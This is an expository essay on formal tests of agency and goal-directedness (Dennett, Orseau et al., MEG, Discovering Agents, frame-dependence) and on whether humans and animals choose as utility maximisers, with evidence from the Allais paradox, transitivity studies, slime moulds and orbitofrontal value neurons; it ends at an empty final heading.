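Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss a thrown stone and a thermostat. Newton's laws directly explain why the stone follows a parabola, but saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. The thermostat, which Dennett considers the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, is a borderline case because its rule and its apparent goal are about equally simple to state.

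Their third case is the part of the go-playing program AlphaGo that picks a move from the current board position without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the description "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a good deal. So something can pass Dennett's test without planning.

In the comments on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), Rohin Shah argues that even if treating a system as rational has worked so far, we may have no reason to expect it to work in circumstances nobody has observed. Shah was discussing arguments about the dangers of AI, but the same problem arises with the two programs that play noughts and crosses. We can predict both by assuming that they want to win, but that doesn't tell us what either would do if the rules changed. jbkjr replied that we could limit ourselves to intentional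 descriptions that keep working in new situations, and agreed that finding them requires assumptions about how the system works inside.

### Goals against rules

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. The input is a record of what a system sensed and did at each step. The observer also needs a list of "devices", each of which is a rule linking what the system senses to what it does, and a list of "agents", each of which pursues some goal in a given environment. The observer works out how probable the recorded actions are under each list, taking a weighted average over its members. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

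$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{G}{G + D}$$

where G is the probability of the recorded actions if the system is an agent and D is their probability if it is a device. If G is 0.009 and D is 0.001, for example, the system is an agent with a probability of 90%.

The experiment used a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each rule determined which of four moves the triangle made, based on what was directly in front of it and which way it had last moved. There were 24 such situations, so there were 4²⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, possible rules. There were only four possible goals, one for reaching each balloon. Both agents and devices could make occasional mistakes.

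| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | Agent | 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to one balloon was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route to another, because the first balloon was much harder to reach. For the triangle that changed direction, Orseau and colleagues had to allow agents to switch goals along the way, because a device explained its movement better than an agent with a single fixed goal.

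Guessing each move with a four-sided die would have predicted the random walk slightly better than either list did, but the method can only answer "agent" or "device". Its verdict on a drifting gas molecule is therefore weak evidence of whether the molecule is an agent.

The answer also depends on what is on the lists. Orseau and colleagues classed another triangle, which followed the walls, as a device because "turn right at a wall" explains its path so simply. They acknowledge that it is tempting to say the triangle wanted to avoid the walls, but avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, so the test could not have attributed that goal to it.

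We could avoid choosing by putting every possible computer program on the list of devices and giving shorter programs more weight. But some of those programs search for the best way to reach a goal, so, as with Yudkowsky's test of short descriptions, the agent explanation could never be more than a fixed factor more probable than the device explanation, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to compute their actions. This could make everything look like an agent, because agents are not penalised for planning time, so they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They rightly call the resulting probability subjective, since an observer who set the penalties differently could reach a different verdict.

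*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a similar measure. A system's "telos" is how much longer the shortest description of its behaviour is than the simplest utility function it maximises. To rule out the constant function, which every behaviour maximises, the measure adds to the function's length the number of bits needed to pick out the system's behaviour from all the behaviours that maximise the same function. A pocket calculator has almost no telos, because its goal of displaying the right answer to each sum takes as long to specify as its behaviour. An imaginary machine that turned everything it could into paperclips would have an enormous amount. People fall in between, since a utility function that fitted a person would be long. These are informed guesses, because nobody can compute the shortest description of a person.

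### How much better than chance?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a probability. The inputs are a causal model of the system and its surroundings, a choice of which variables count as its decisions, and a utility function that it might be maximising. The output is the extent to which this utility function helps us predict the decisions:

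$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\ln \pi_\beta(D) - \ln \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". The sum runs over the decisions D, π is the system's actual behaviour, and n_D is the number of options at each decision. π_β(D) is the probability that an imperfect maximiser of U would make the same choice as the system in the same situation. The imperfect maximiser follows the same softmax rule as the antelope, and we set β to whichever value predicts the system best. We then subtract the logarithm of 1/n_D, the probability of guessing the choice at random.

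In one example, a mouse starts between two squares, sees which one contains cheese, and goes there 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The imperfect maximiser predicts the mouse best when β = ln 2, or about 0.69, because it then also gets the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choice is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing gives ln ½, or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always got the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options, and a mouse that tossed a coin would score 0.

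A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. The best value of β would then be minus infinity, which describes something that reliably does the worst thing available. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could make such scores negative, but they don't, for simplicity. They argue that the score reflects how unlikely the result is to be an accident. This seems reasonable, because a mouse has to find out where the cheese is to avoid it every time. A high score therefore shows that cheese matters to the mouse's behaviour, but not whether the mouse wants it.

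Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system always scores 0 for a utility function that its decisions can't affect. If we don't know the utility function, we can try many and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this on a windy grid with a cliff along one edge and a goal in the corner. The best possible route scored 37.8 for the true utility function when there was one goal square, but only 18.9 when there were four, because succeeding was easier and so was weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between about 32 and 35, because the route always led to the nearest goal squares and so looked like an attempt to reach those squares in particular.

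The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. MacDermott and colleagues admit that any deterministic system gets the maximum score if its utility function can depend on its own actions, so the function must depend instead on what the actions bring about. Even this restriction doesn't exclude a marble in a bowl. If we treat each of its movements as a choice between uphill and downhill, a marble released from rest always goes down and gets the same score as the perfect mouse.

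For a gas, the score depends on how often we look. Suppose 60 of the toy gas's 100 molecules are on the left, and one molecule, picked at random, crosses to the other side. The split becomes more even with probability 0.6, which scores only 0.02. If we instead check much later, the split has nearly always become more even, and the score is close to 0.69.

### Would it have acted differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The paper argues that we can't identify agents from what they actually do, using the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit, however, would set a different price if it learned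 that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

"Discovering Agents" tests whether a system is an agent by changing the effects of its actions and checking whether its behaviour adapts. In its example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the ice is made so slippery that the mouse slips three times out of four, these probabilities swap. A mouse that has had time to learn about the change will start going left.

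We then have to check why the mouse's behaviour changed. If its choice no longer affected where it ended up, it would have no reason to respond to the ice, so a mouse that went on responding wouldn't be acting for the sake of the outcome. We can use the same method to find out what the mouse cares about. If we give it cheese at random wherever it goes, it stops caring about the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. The method produces a diagram showing which variables are decisions, which are utilities, and which of them belong to the same agent.

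A marble in a bowl fails this test, even though it rolls to a new lowest point when we tilt the bowl. The slope pushes the marble directly, and would do so whatever happened afterwards. If a hammer smashed every marble that reached the bottom, marbles would still roll there, however often we repeated the experiment.

The thermostat also fails. If an engineer replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat switches it on when the room is cold and makes the room colder. A person whose hot and cold taps have been swapped makes the mistake once or twice and then learns. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, even though the thermostat alone is not. They conclude the same about most programs that learn by trial and error, because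 the training process adapts but the finished program doesn't. They consider this an important insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

This is probably the most useful of the formal tests for parts of a mind. For example, someone could remove everything interesting from a phone and see whether its owner still checks it. This changes the effect of checking but leaves the cue in place. If the habit persists, it is more like the thermostat than the mouse. Whatever created the habit might still qualify as an agent, but that is presumably the person's whole learning system.

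To prove that their method finds exactly the right agents, Kenton and colleagues have to assume that every agent chooses perfectly after every change and never switches between equally good options without a reason. Real mice violate both assumptions. The method also requires a model that separates ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is. MacDermott and colleagues object that we can represent the same situation without mechanism variables, in which case the method finds no agent. They also prefer a score to a yes-or-no answer, but they acknowledge that their score describes a system only in the circumstances in which we observe it. They suggest measuring the score again after changes like those that Kenton and colleagues make.

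### Can water change its aim?

In an online discussion of optimisation, one participant called water flowing downhill an optimisation process. When a sceptic asked what it optimised, the participant said entropy. The microscopic laws of physics equally allow water to flow uphill, so we need statistical mechanics to explain why it flows down.

The sceptic replied that a quantity can rise steadily without anything optimising it. A country's output may grow every year, but that doesn't show that the country is maximising it. The sceptic also complained that the participant had watched what happened and then made up an objective to fit.

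A third participant pointed out that scientists often find objectives in this way. Economists infer preferences from choices, and biologists measure fitness by counting surviving offspring. This isn't circular as long as they use past observations to predict new ones. In this participant's view, water lacks "retargetability". If we change the environment, natural selection will take a population in a different direction by the same mechanism. If we train a person to have different tastes, the person will make different choices by the same reasoning. But it is hard to see how we could change what counts as "downhill" for water, though the participant made an exception for iron balls rolling on a table with adjustable magnets underneath.

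The first participant answered that water will find a low point on any surface, so anyone who can shape the ground can use it to minimise whatever function they like. The participant also said that nobody else seemed to include retargetability in the definition of optimisation.

The answer about shaping the ground is good, but it shows only that we can move the lowest point, and water still flows to it. Similarly, we can move a mouse's cheese without changing what the mouse wants. The third participant needs a change inside the system that gives it a new target and leaves the rest of its machinery alone, like the small change to a robot's memory that Flint describes. Water has nothing inside it that we could change in this way.

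You can give a thermostat a new target in a second by turning the dial from 20 to 18 degrees, whereas changing a person's tastes can take years. So retargetability is a good way to exclude water, but it can't measure how much of an agent something is. Kenton and colleagues also find it unclear how to use Flint's version of the idea to locate an agent, because changing almost any part of a system changes the outcome.

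### Looking inside

The tests so far have looked mostly at how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. A participant in another online discussion proposed looking at what happens inside the system. On this view, an agent considers several possible actions, evaluates them and carries out the one that best satisfies its preferences. A planet isn't an agent because nothing in it does this.

One critic retorted that people are made of meat. A theory that attributes preferences to a person but not to a tree or a rock has to explain where the line is and why, without simply relying on our sympathy for things like ourselves. The reply was that the meat clearly carries out the relevant kind of computation and the rock doesn't. The critic didn't exactly disagree, but knew of no way to make that judgement precise.

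Another participant thought even a planet might qualify as an agent. The laws of physics determine where it would go if other bodies had different masses, so in some sense it contains alternatives, and we could say it prefers to obey those laws. Others answered that we can derive a planet's path by maximising or minimising many different functions, and nothing makes one of them the planet's preference. We also can't tell from its orbit whether it has preferences it is unable to act on.

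The participant who had defended the planet gave a better argument for drawing the line somewhere. With enough ingenuity, we can interpret the jostling atoms in a rock as any calculation we like, but we have to add to the interpretation for each new step, so we are doing the calculation ourselves. With a chess player, we can fix the interpretation in advance and still learn from what the player does. If the player mutters about losing a bishop and then rejects a move, we can find out which alternatives the player considered.

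Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, give a precise test of internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which one has to act without seeing everything that matters. The test starts with a complete description of a machine, including how its internal state changes with each input and which output it produces in each state. Biehl and Virgo then look for a way to read every internal state as a belief. The beliefs needn't be true, but they must change according to Bayes' rule, and the machine's actions must be the best ones for some goal, given those beliefs. Biehl and Virgo ask only whether the interpretation is consistent, whereas Dennett asks whether it helps us predict anything.

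A simple counter can pass this test. Suppose an urn is equally likely to hold two-thirds red balls and one-third blue, or the reverse. A machine adds 1 to its count whenever someone draws a red ball and puts it back, and subtracts 1 for a blue ball. Each red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red, so we can read a count of 3 as a belief that those odds are 8 to 1. If the machine lights a lamp whenever its count is above zero, we can interpret it as trying to report which colour is more common. But a counter at a shop door, which adds 1 when someone enters and subtracts 1 when someone leaves, could work in the same way, so we could also interpret it as a rational agent guessing what is in an urn. The test rules out systems whose states don't fit together like beliefs, but it doesn't show that the remaining systems have beliefs.

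Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, avoid interpreting a system's states and look only at how it transforms its inputs. They argue that behaviour alone is misleading, because the best poker player at the table can lose through bad luck. They sort systems into three classes:

- Class I systems react to the present input and have no memory.
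- Class II systems also respond to past inputs, but always by the same rule.
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity.

In the simplest Class III system,

$$R_t = T_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)$$

where I is the input, R the response, T the rule that turns one into the other, and ε random noise. G updates the rule after every response. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, although they don't say that all of them are.

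We can identify a system's class by feeding it a signal that rises and falls and plotting its output against its input. The points lie on fixed lines if the system has no memory, but form a loop if it does, because the same input then has different effects depending on what came before. If the rule governing the system's response is changing, the loop drifts. Kagan and colleagues simulated all three cases. A thermostatic switch produced fixed lines, and a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, produced a steady loop. A memristor that also adjusted its own sensitivity produced a drifting loop.

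Kagan and colleagues put the classic on/off thermostat in Class I but the "bang-bang" thermostat in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" to mean much the same thing as on/off. Their simulated switch also turns on and off on a fixed schedule, whatever its input, so it isn't much like a thermostat. A river's response to rain depends on how it has flowed before, because rivers wear away their beds. This seems to put the river in Class III, above a chess program that plays very well but never learns. The river isn't a counterexample if the condition is only necessary for agency, but the chess program might be, because it considers alternatives and chooses between them.

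### Does the answer depend on the frame?

All these tests require the person applying them to make choices, such as which goals to list or which variables to measure. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a common definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that whether a system has each property depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

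One test is whether a boundary separates the agent from its surroundings, but that boundary can be unclear. When a person feels their way with a stick, the stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Another test is whether the action comes from within the system. A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall that collapses under a wrecking ball is moved from outside. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether their method finds an agent depends on which variables the model includes.

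Whether a system has a goal depends on how we separate meaningful goals from trivial ones, such as a broken thermostat's supposed goal of always setting the room to 20 degrees. Whether it adapts depends on which changes we count. A system that turns left at red lights and right at green ones adapts if we count changes in its behaviour, but not if we count only changes in the rule it follows.

Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system, and therefore not objective. That doesn't follow, because a fact can depend on where we draw a boundary, as a city's population does. If we study the thermostat without its designers, it is still a fact that the thermostat doesn't adapt when someone replaces the heater.

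However, Abel and colleagues go too far when they call the choice of frame arbitrary. Some choices are better than others for a given purpose, and they suggest that we might choose the frame that gives the best predictions or explanations, as Dennett would. They also say they have not yet defined reference frames mathematically or proved their claim. Until somebody does, we can't tell how contrived a frame would have to be to make a marble an agent, or to stop a chess player from being one.

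Except for the goal-directedness score, the tests agree fairly well about the marble and the chess player. They disagree about the cases in between, and the bacterium is the hardest of these to classify. *E. coli*'s rule for tumbling is so short that we can predict its swimming without mentioning goals. If the chemicals it swims towards became poisonous, a single bacterium would keep swimming towards them, but natural selection would favour bacteria that didn't. It therefore resembles the thermostat, with evolution in place of the designers. Unlike the thermostat, it also adjusts its sensitivity to suit the level of chemicals around it, much as the adaptive memristor adjusts to its input.

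An asterisk in the table marks a verdict taken from the sources. For the chess player, the sources' verdicts are about people or brains in general. Unmarked entries apply the tests to new cases and are open to dispute.

| Test | Gas | Marble | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chess player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: does treating it as rational help? | No | No | Barely* | A little | Yes |
| Orseau and colleagues: device or agent? | Device | Device | Borderline* | Device | Agent |
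| MacDermott and colleagues: goal-directedness score | Low or high, depending on the variables | High | High | Moderate | High |
| Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt if its actions had other effects? | No | No | No*, but yes with its designers* | No, but yes with natural selection | Yes* |
| Can an internal change give it a new target? | No | No | Yes | Yes, by mutation | Yes |
| Does it evaluate alternatives? | No | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
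| Kagan and colleagues: class | II | II | I or II* | III | III* |

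## Do people and animals behave as if they maximised a utility function?

The chess player passes nearly every test for being an agent, but a utility function may still not fit the player's choices, because someone can pursue goals and have preferences that violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Economists and psychologists have tested how consistently people and animals choose. Neuroscientists have looked for brain signals that represent the value of each option, and other researchers have tested whether animals act for the sake of the results they expect. A creature might do well on one of these tests and badly on another, for example by choosing consistently without computing any values, or by pursuing a goal while having inconsistent preferences.

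### The Allais problem

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described two choices between gambles that cause trouble for expected utility theory. In a common version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets and wins a prize, shown here in millions of dollars:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

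Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain to make them a millionaire. They also prefer D to C, because D's prize is five times as large and only slightly less likely. No utility function fits both answers. If A has a higher expected utility than B, then

$$u(1) > 0.01\,u(0) + 0.10\,u(5) + 0.89\,u(1)$$

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.01\,u(0) + 0.10\,u(5)$$

If D has a higher expected utility than C, then

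$$0.90\,u(0) + 0.10\,u(5) > 0.89\,u(0) + 0.11\,u(1)$$

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

$$0.01\,u(0) + 0.10\,u(5) > 0.11\,u(1)$$

This contradicts the result for A and B, whatever utilities we give the three prizes.

People who give these answers violate the independence axiom. On tickets 12–100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. If we ignore those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Savage admitted to giving the common answers at first, but switched from D to C after writing the gambles out as tickets.

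In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a version of the Allais paradox with smaller, imaginary prizes on 72 people. Given a choice between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, 82% took the certain money. But 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. The effect doesn't appear in every version. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022), by Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko, reviewed 81 experiments and found that the effect was most likely with large, hypothetical prizes.

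We can rescue expected utility by redescribing the outcomes. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million, so we might say that they get "nothing, plus regret", which is worse than getting nothing from D. This is psychologically plausible, but redescribing outcomes too freely would let the theory fit any choices, as with circular preferences.

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, point out that a simple rule called the priority heuristic can also explain the common answers, without using expected utility. A person following it first compares the worst outcomes, and chooses the gamble with the better one if the difference is at least a tenth of the largest prize. A's worst outcome is a million better than B's, and a tenth of the largest prize is half a million, so the person takes A. The worst outcome of both C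 and D is nothing, so the person compares the chances of getting nothing, which are 89% and 90%. That difference is too small to matter under the rule, so the person compares the best outcomes and takes D.

The Allais problem is evidence that people's choices between gambles don't always fit expected utility theory. But it doesn't suggest that people have no goals, since everyone who answers presumably wants the money.

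### Preferences that go round in circles

A violation of transitivity would be more serious, because no utility function of any kind can represent preferences that form a cycle. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky tried to produce such cycles with five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
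| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Tversky offered people choices between five gambles, a to e, showing each chance of winning as a slice of a circle and each prize as a number. The slices for neighbouring gambles look almost the same, so a person might choose by the prize, preferring a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But the difference between the slices for a and e is obvious, so the same person might prefer e to a. Tversky gave 18 Harvard students a preliminary test, picked the eight who showed signs of this pattern, and offered them each pair of gambles 20 times. Most of the eight tended to have cyclical preferences.

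Later researchers doubted that this showed circular preferences. Tversky had picked the eight people most likely to have them, and when Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985, they found statistically significant evidence of circular preferences in only one of those people.

People also change their minds. The three lunch voters' majority preferences formed a cycle, and one person's choices can form the same cycle if they have each voter's ranking on a third of days. This person's preferences are transitive on any given day. Over a year, though, they will choose curry over the sandwich, the sandwich over soup, and soup over curry, each two-thirds of the time. So a cycle in someone's most frequent choices doesn't prove that they ever had circular preferences.

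If a person always has some transitive ranking, even one that changes from day to day, the probabilities of their choices must satisfy

$$P(a \text{ over } b) + P(b \text{ over } c) - P(a \text{ over } c) \le 1$$

The person with changing tastes in lunch just meets this condition, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If each choice in the cycle had a probability of 0.8, the total would be 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, and changing tastes couldn't explain the choices. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober applied such conditions to earlier data and to a new experiment with 18 people in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They found few violations beyond those expected by chance. Truly circular preferences therefore seem to be rare, at least for simple gambles.

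### How consistent are ordinary people?

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman gave 25 problems each to a much larger group of 1,182 Dutch adults. In each problem, the person divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each had an equal chance. The price of putting money in each account varied from problem to problem.

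Suppose a person has a budget of 100, and money in Y costs twice as much as money in X. They choose 20 in X and 40 in Y, which costs 20 + 80 = 100. In another problem, X costs twice as much as Y, and they choose 40 in X and 20 in Y, again for 100. In the first problem, 40 in X and 20 in Y would have cost only 80, so they seem to prefer what they chose to that option. By the same reasoning, they seem to have the opposite preference in the second problem. The contradiction disappears if we cut both budgets to 80%, so this person gets a consistency score of 0.8. Someone with a score of 1 has made choices that fit some utility function on which more money is better.

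The average score was 0.88, which means that removing the contradictions required cutting people's budgets by about 12% on average. People with more education and higher incomes were more consistent on average, as were younger people. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth on average, although this doesn't show that consistency made them wealthier.

These results suggest that a utility function is a good approximation for many people and a poor one for others. But a high score doesn't show that someone is maximising expected utility in any sensible way. For example, someone who always put everything in account X would get a perfect score, even though Y was equally likely to pay out and was sometimes cheaper, because their choices would fit a utility function that counts only the money in X.

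### A slime mould and a third option

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single huge cell with no brain that spreads out in search of food and avoids light. According to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the species, it consistently chooses the better of two options that differ in only one respect, such as the concentration of food. Most of these choices require only moving towards or away from a stimulus.

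In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered slime moulds a dark patch with 3% oatmeal and a brightly lit patch with 5%, and the slime moulds chose each about equally often. They then added a dark patch with only 1% oatmeal. This was clearly worse than the other dark patch, so it should have made no difference. But the slime moulds now chose the 3% patch more than three times as often as the 5% patch, although their preferences were still transitive.

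*Decision-making without a brain* points out that humans, starlings, honeybees and grey jays can make the same kind of economically irrational choice. But *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that house-hunting *Temnothorax* ants can avoid this mistake when they choose as a colony.

The slime moulds' behaviour doesn't fit fixed utilities, even if we allow for random errors. Under the softmax rule, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options depends only on those options' utilities, so adding a third option can't change it.

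A system in thermal equilibrium does obey this rule. If a molecule is in one state three times as often as another, giving it access to a third state doesn't change that ratio. So the molecule is more consistent than the slime mould and many people, which makes it hard to use consistency as evidence of agency. If anything, people's inconsistencies are a reason to look at how they choose, because they show that people's choices depend on more than a fixed set of utilities.

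### Neurons that track the value of juice

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published evidence that monkeys' brains represent value. They offered two monkeys different amounts of two juices and recorded 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains how they measured value. If a monkey takes one unit of grape juice over three of apple juice half the time, the two offers are worth the same to it. Some neurons fired at about the same rate whichever of these the monkey took, and the same was true of two units of grape juice and six of apple.

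*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three types of neuron from this experiment. Suppose the monkey can have one unit of grape juice, worth 3, or four units of apple juice, worth 4, and it chooses the apple juice. An "offer value" neuron for grape juice responds to the 3, a "chosen value" neuron responds to the 4, and a "taste" neuron only registers that the monkey chose apple. The responses didn't depend on which side of the screen each juice was on or where the monkey had to look to get it.

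Padoa-Schioppa and Assad then added a third juice. Neurons that responded to the value of juice B responded the same way whether the alternative was A or C. Choices based on such fixed values have to be transitive. If A is worth 5, B is worth 3 and C is worth 2 whatever else is available, a monkey that always chooses the more valuable juice can't prefer C to A. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also cite a study of people with damage to this region, whose choices between foods violated transitivity more often than other people's.

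Later experiments support parts of this picture. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, found that as monkeys became sated with a reward, the responses of neurons in this region tracked the fall in its value. *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* reports that monkeys' choices and the responses of neurons in the amygdala both fit one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, though monkeys can satisfy this axiom without satisfying the others. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted the comparison of values, which suggests that its activity helps to produce the choice.

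Evidence from rats is mixed. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off part of the orbitofrontal cortex did not change rats' choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* gives the region a leading role, but acknowledges that earlier lesion and inactivation studies conflict. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest that the corresponding parts of rat and monkey brains may not be very similar.

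### Does the brain need a common currency?

Hayden and Niv doubt that any of these neurons represent value in the economist's sense, meaning a single scale on which the brain can place any good and so compare juice with rest or money with time. They accept that the brain may be able to compute such values when necessary, but deny that it usually chooses this way.

They point out that anything that influences choice will correlate with value. A monkey pays more attention to a juice it prefers and moves more vigorously to get it, so a neuron that tracks attention or vigour could appear to track value. If an experiment uses only a few juices, a neuron that responds to which juice is offered could also appear to track value by chance.

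An earlier experiment found that some neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv conclude that these neurons show which option the animal prefers, and so reflect the result of a comparison rather than the values that go into it. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think the neurons adjust to the range of rewards available, so the same firing rate can stand for a small reward in one situation and a large one in another. In their account, the earlier experiment is compatible with the three-juice experiment.

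Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value on a common scale, they should respond to a new combination of two 0.1 ml offers of juice as they do to a single 0.2 ml offer. Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had tried this.

They also describe how an animal could learn to choose well without storing the value of each action. Suppose four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner can strengthen its tendency to repeat an action when the result is better than expected and weaken it when the result is worse. It may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always gets three drops, but these numbers don't record that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

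One experiment suggests that people sometimes learn in this way. Participants learned which of two options won money more often, and which of another two lost money less often. When they later chose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, they tended to choose the one that lost money. This choice makes sense if they had learned to favour one option in each pair, but it is a bad one if they had learned the options' values.

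### Replies and newer evidence

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that the learner in the juice example does use value, but when learning rather than when choosing. To decide how much to strengthen or weaken a tendency, it has to measure how good the results were, and this measure must cover food, safety and whatever else it cares about. Sripada makes a similar point about shortcuts such as the priority heuristic. People have to decide which shortcut to use, and there is evidence that they learn to do this by weighing how well each one works against the time and effort it takes.

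This is a good defence of the claim that value matters somewhere in the process, but it requires dropping the simpler claim that people choose by comparing the values of their options. A person who has finished learning might no longer consult any values, much as a thermostat works without repeating its designers' reasoning.

Sripada also distinguishes the value a brain uses from the utility function an economist derives from choices. The brain might assign a meal a higher or lower value depending on what else is on the menu. It would then have a value signal, but its choices might not fit any fixed utility function. So the slime moulds' behaviour isn't evidence that they lack an internal measure of value, and a monkey's value neurons aren't evidence that its preferences satisfy the axioms.

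*Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* (Perkins and Rich, 2025) supports Hayden and Niv on what the neurons do. Two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of delivery. Separate coloured bars showed each drink's sweetness and probability, so the researchers could tell from a monkey's eye movements which attribute of which drink it was considering. Whether a taller or shorter bar was better depended on its colour.

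The monkeys made more mistakes when the two sweetness bars, or the two probability bars, followed different rules, but mixing the rules within a single drink made no difference. This suggests that the monkeys compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability. Of the 322 neurons recorded, only about 10% responded to the combined value of the chosen drink at any one time, while 20–30% responded to just one of its features. For example, when a monkey looked at one drink's sweetness, some neurons tended to fire more if that sweetness was high and less if the other drink's sweetness was high.

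Benjamin Hayden argues in a commentary, *Compare first, evaluate later* (2025), that this challenges the standard theory, in which the brain evaluates each option before comparing them. It does challenge the theory of how the brain chooses, but not necessarily the claim that the monkeys behave as if they maximised a utility function. Let s be a drink's sweetness, p its probability, and v and w the weights the monkey gives to each. Then

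$$v(s_A - s_B) + w(p_A - p_B) = (v s_A + w p_A) - (v s_B + w p_B)$$

On the left, the monkey compares the drinks feature by feature and adds up the differences. On the right, it works out a total for each drink and compares the totals. Both methods always give the same choice, so we can only tell them apart by studying how the monkey reaches it.

However, the monkeys' choices departed from expected utility theory, which multiplies the utility of a reward by its probability. Perkins and Rich found that adding sweetness and probability together predicted the choices better. The experiment involved only two highly trained monkeys, and showing each feature as a separate bar may have encouraged them to compare bars. A 2026 review, *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, still lists it as an open question whether every choice requires the brain to compute a combined value.

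### Rats that stop working for bad food

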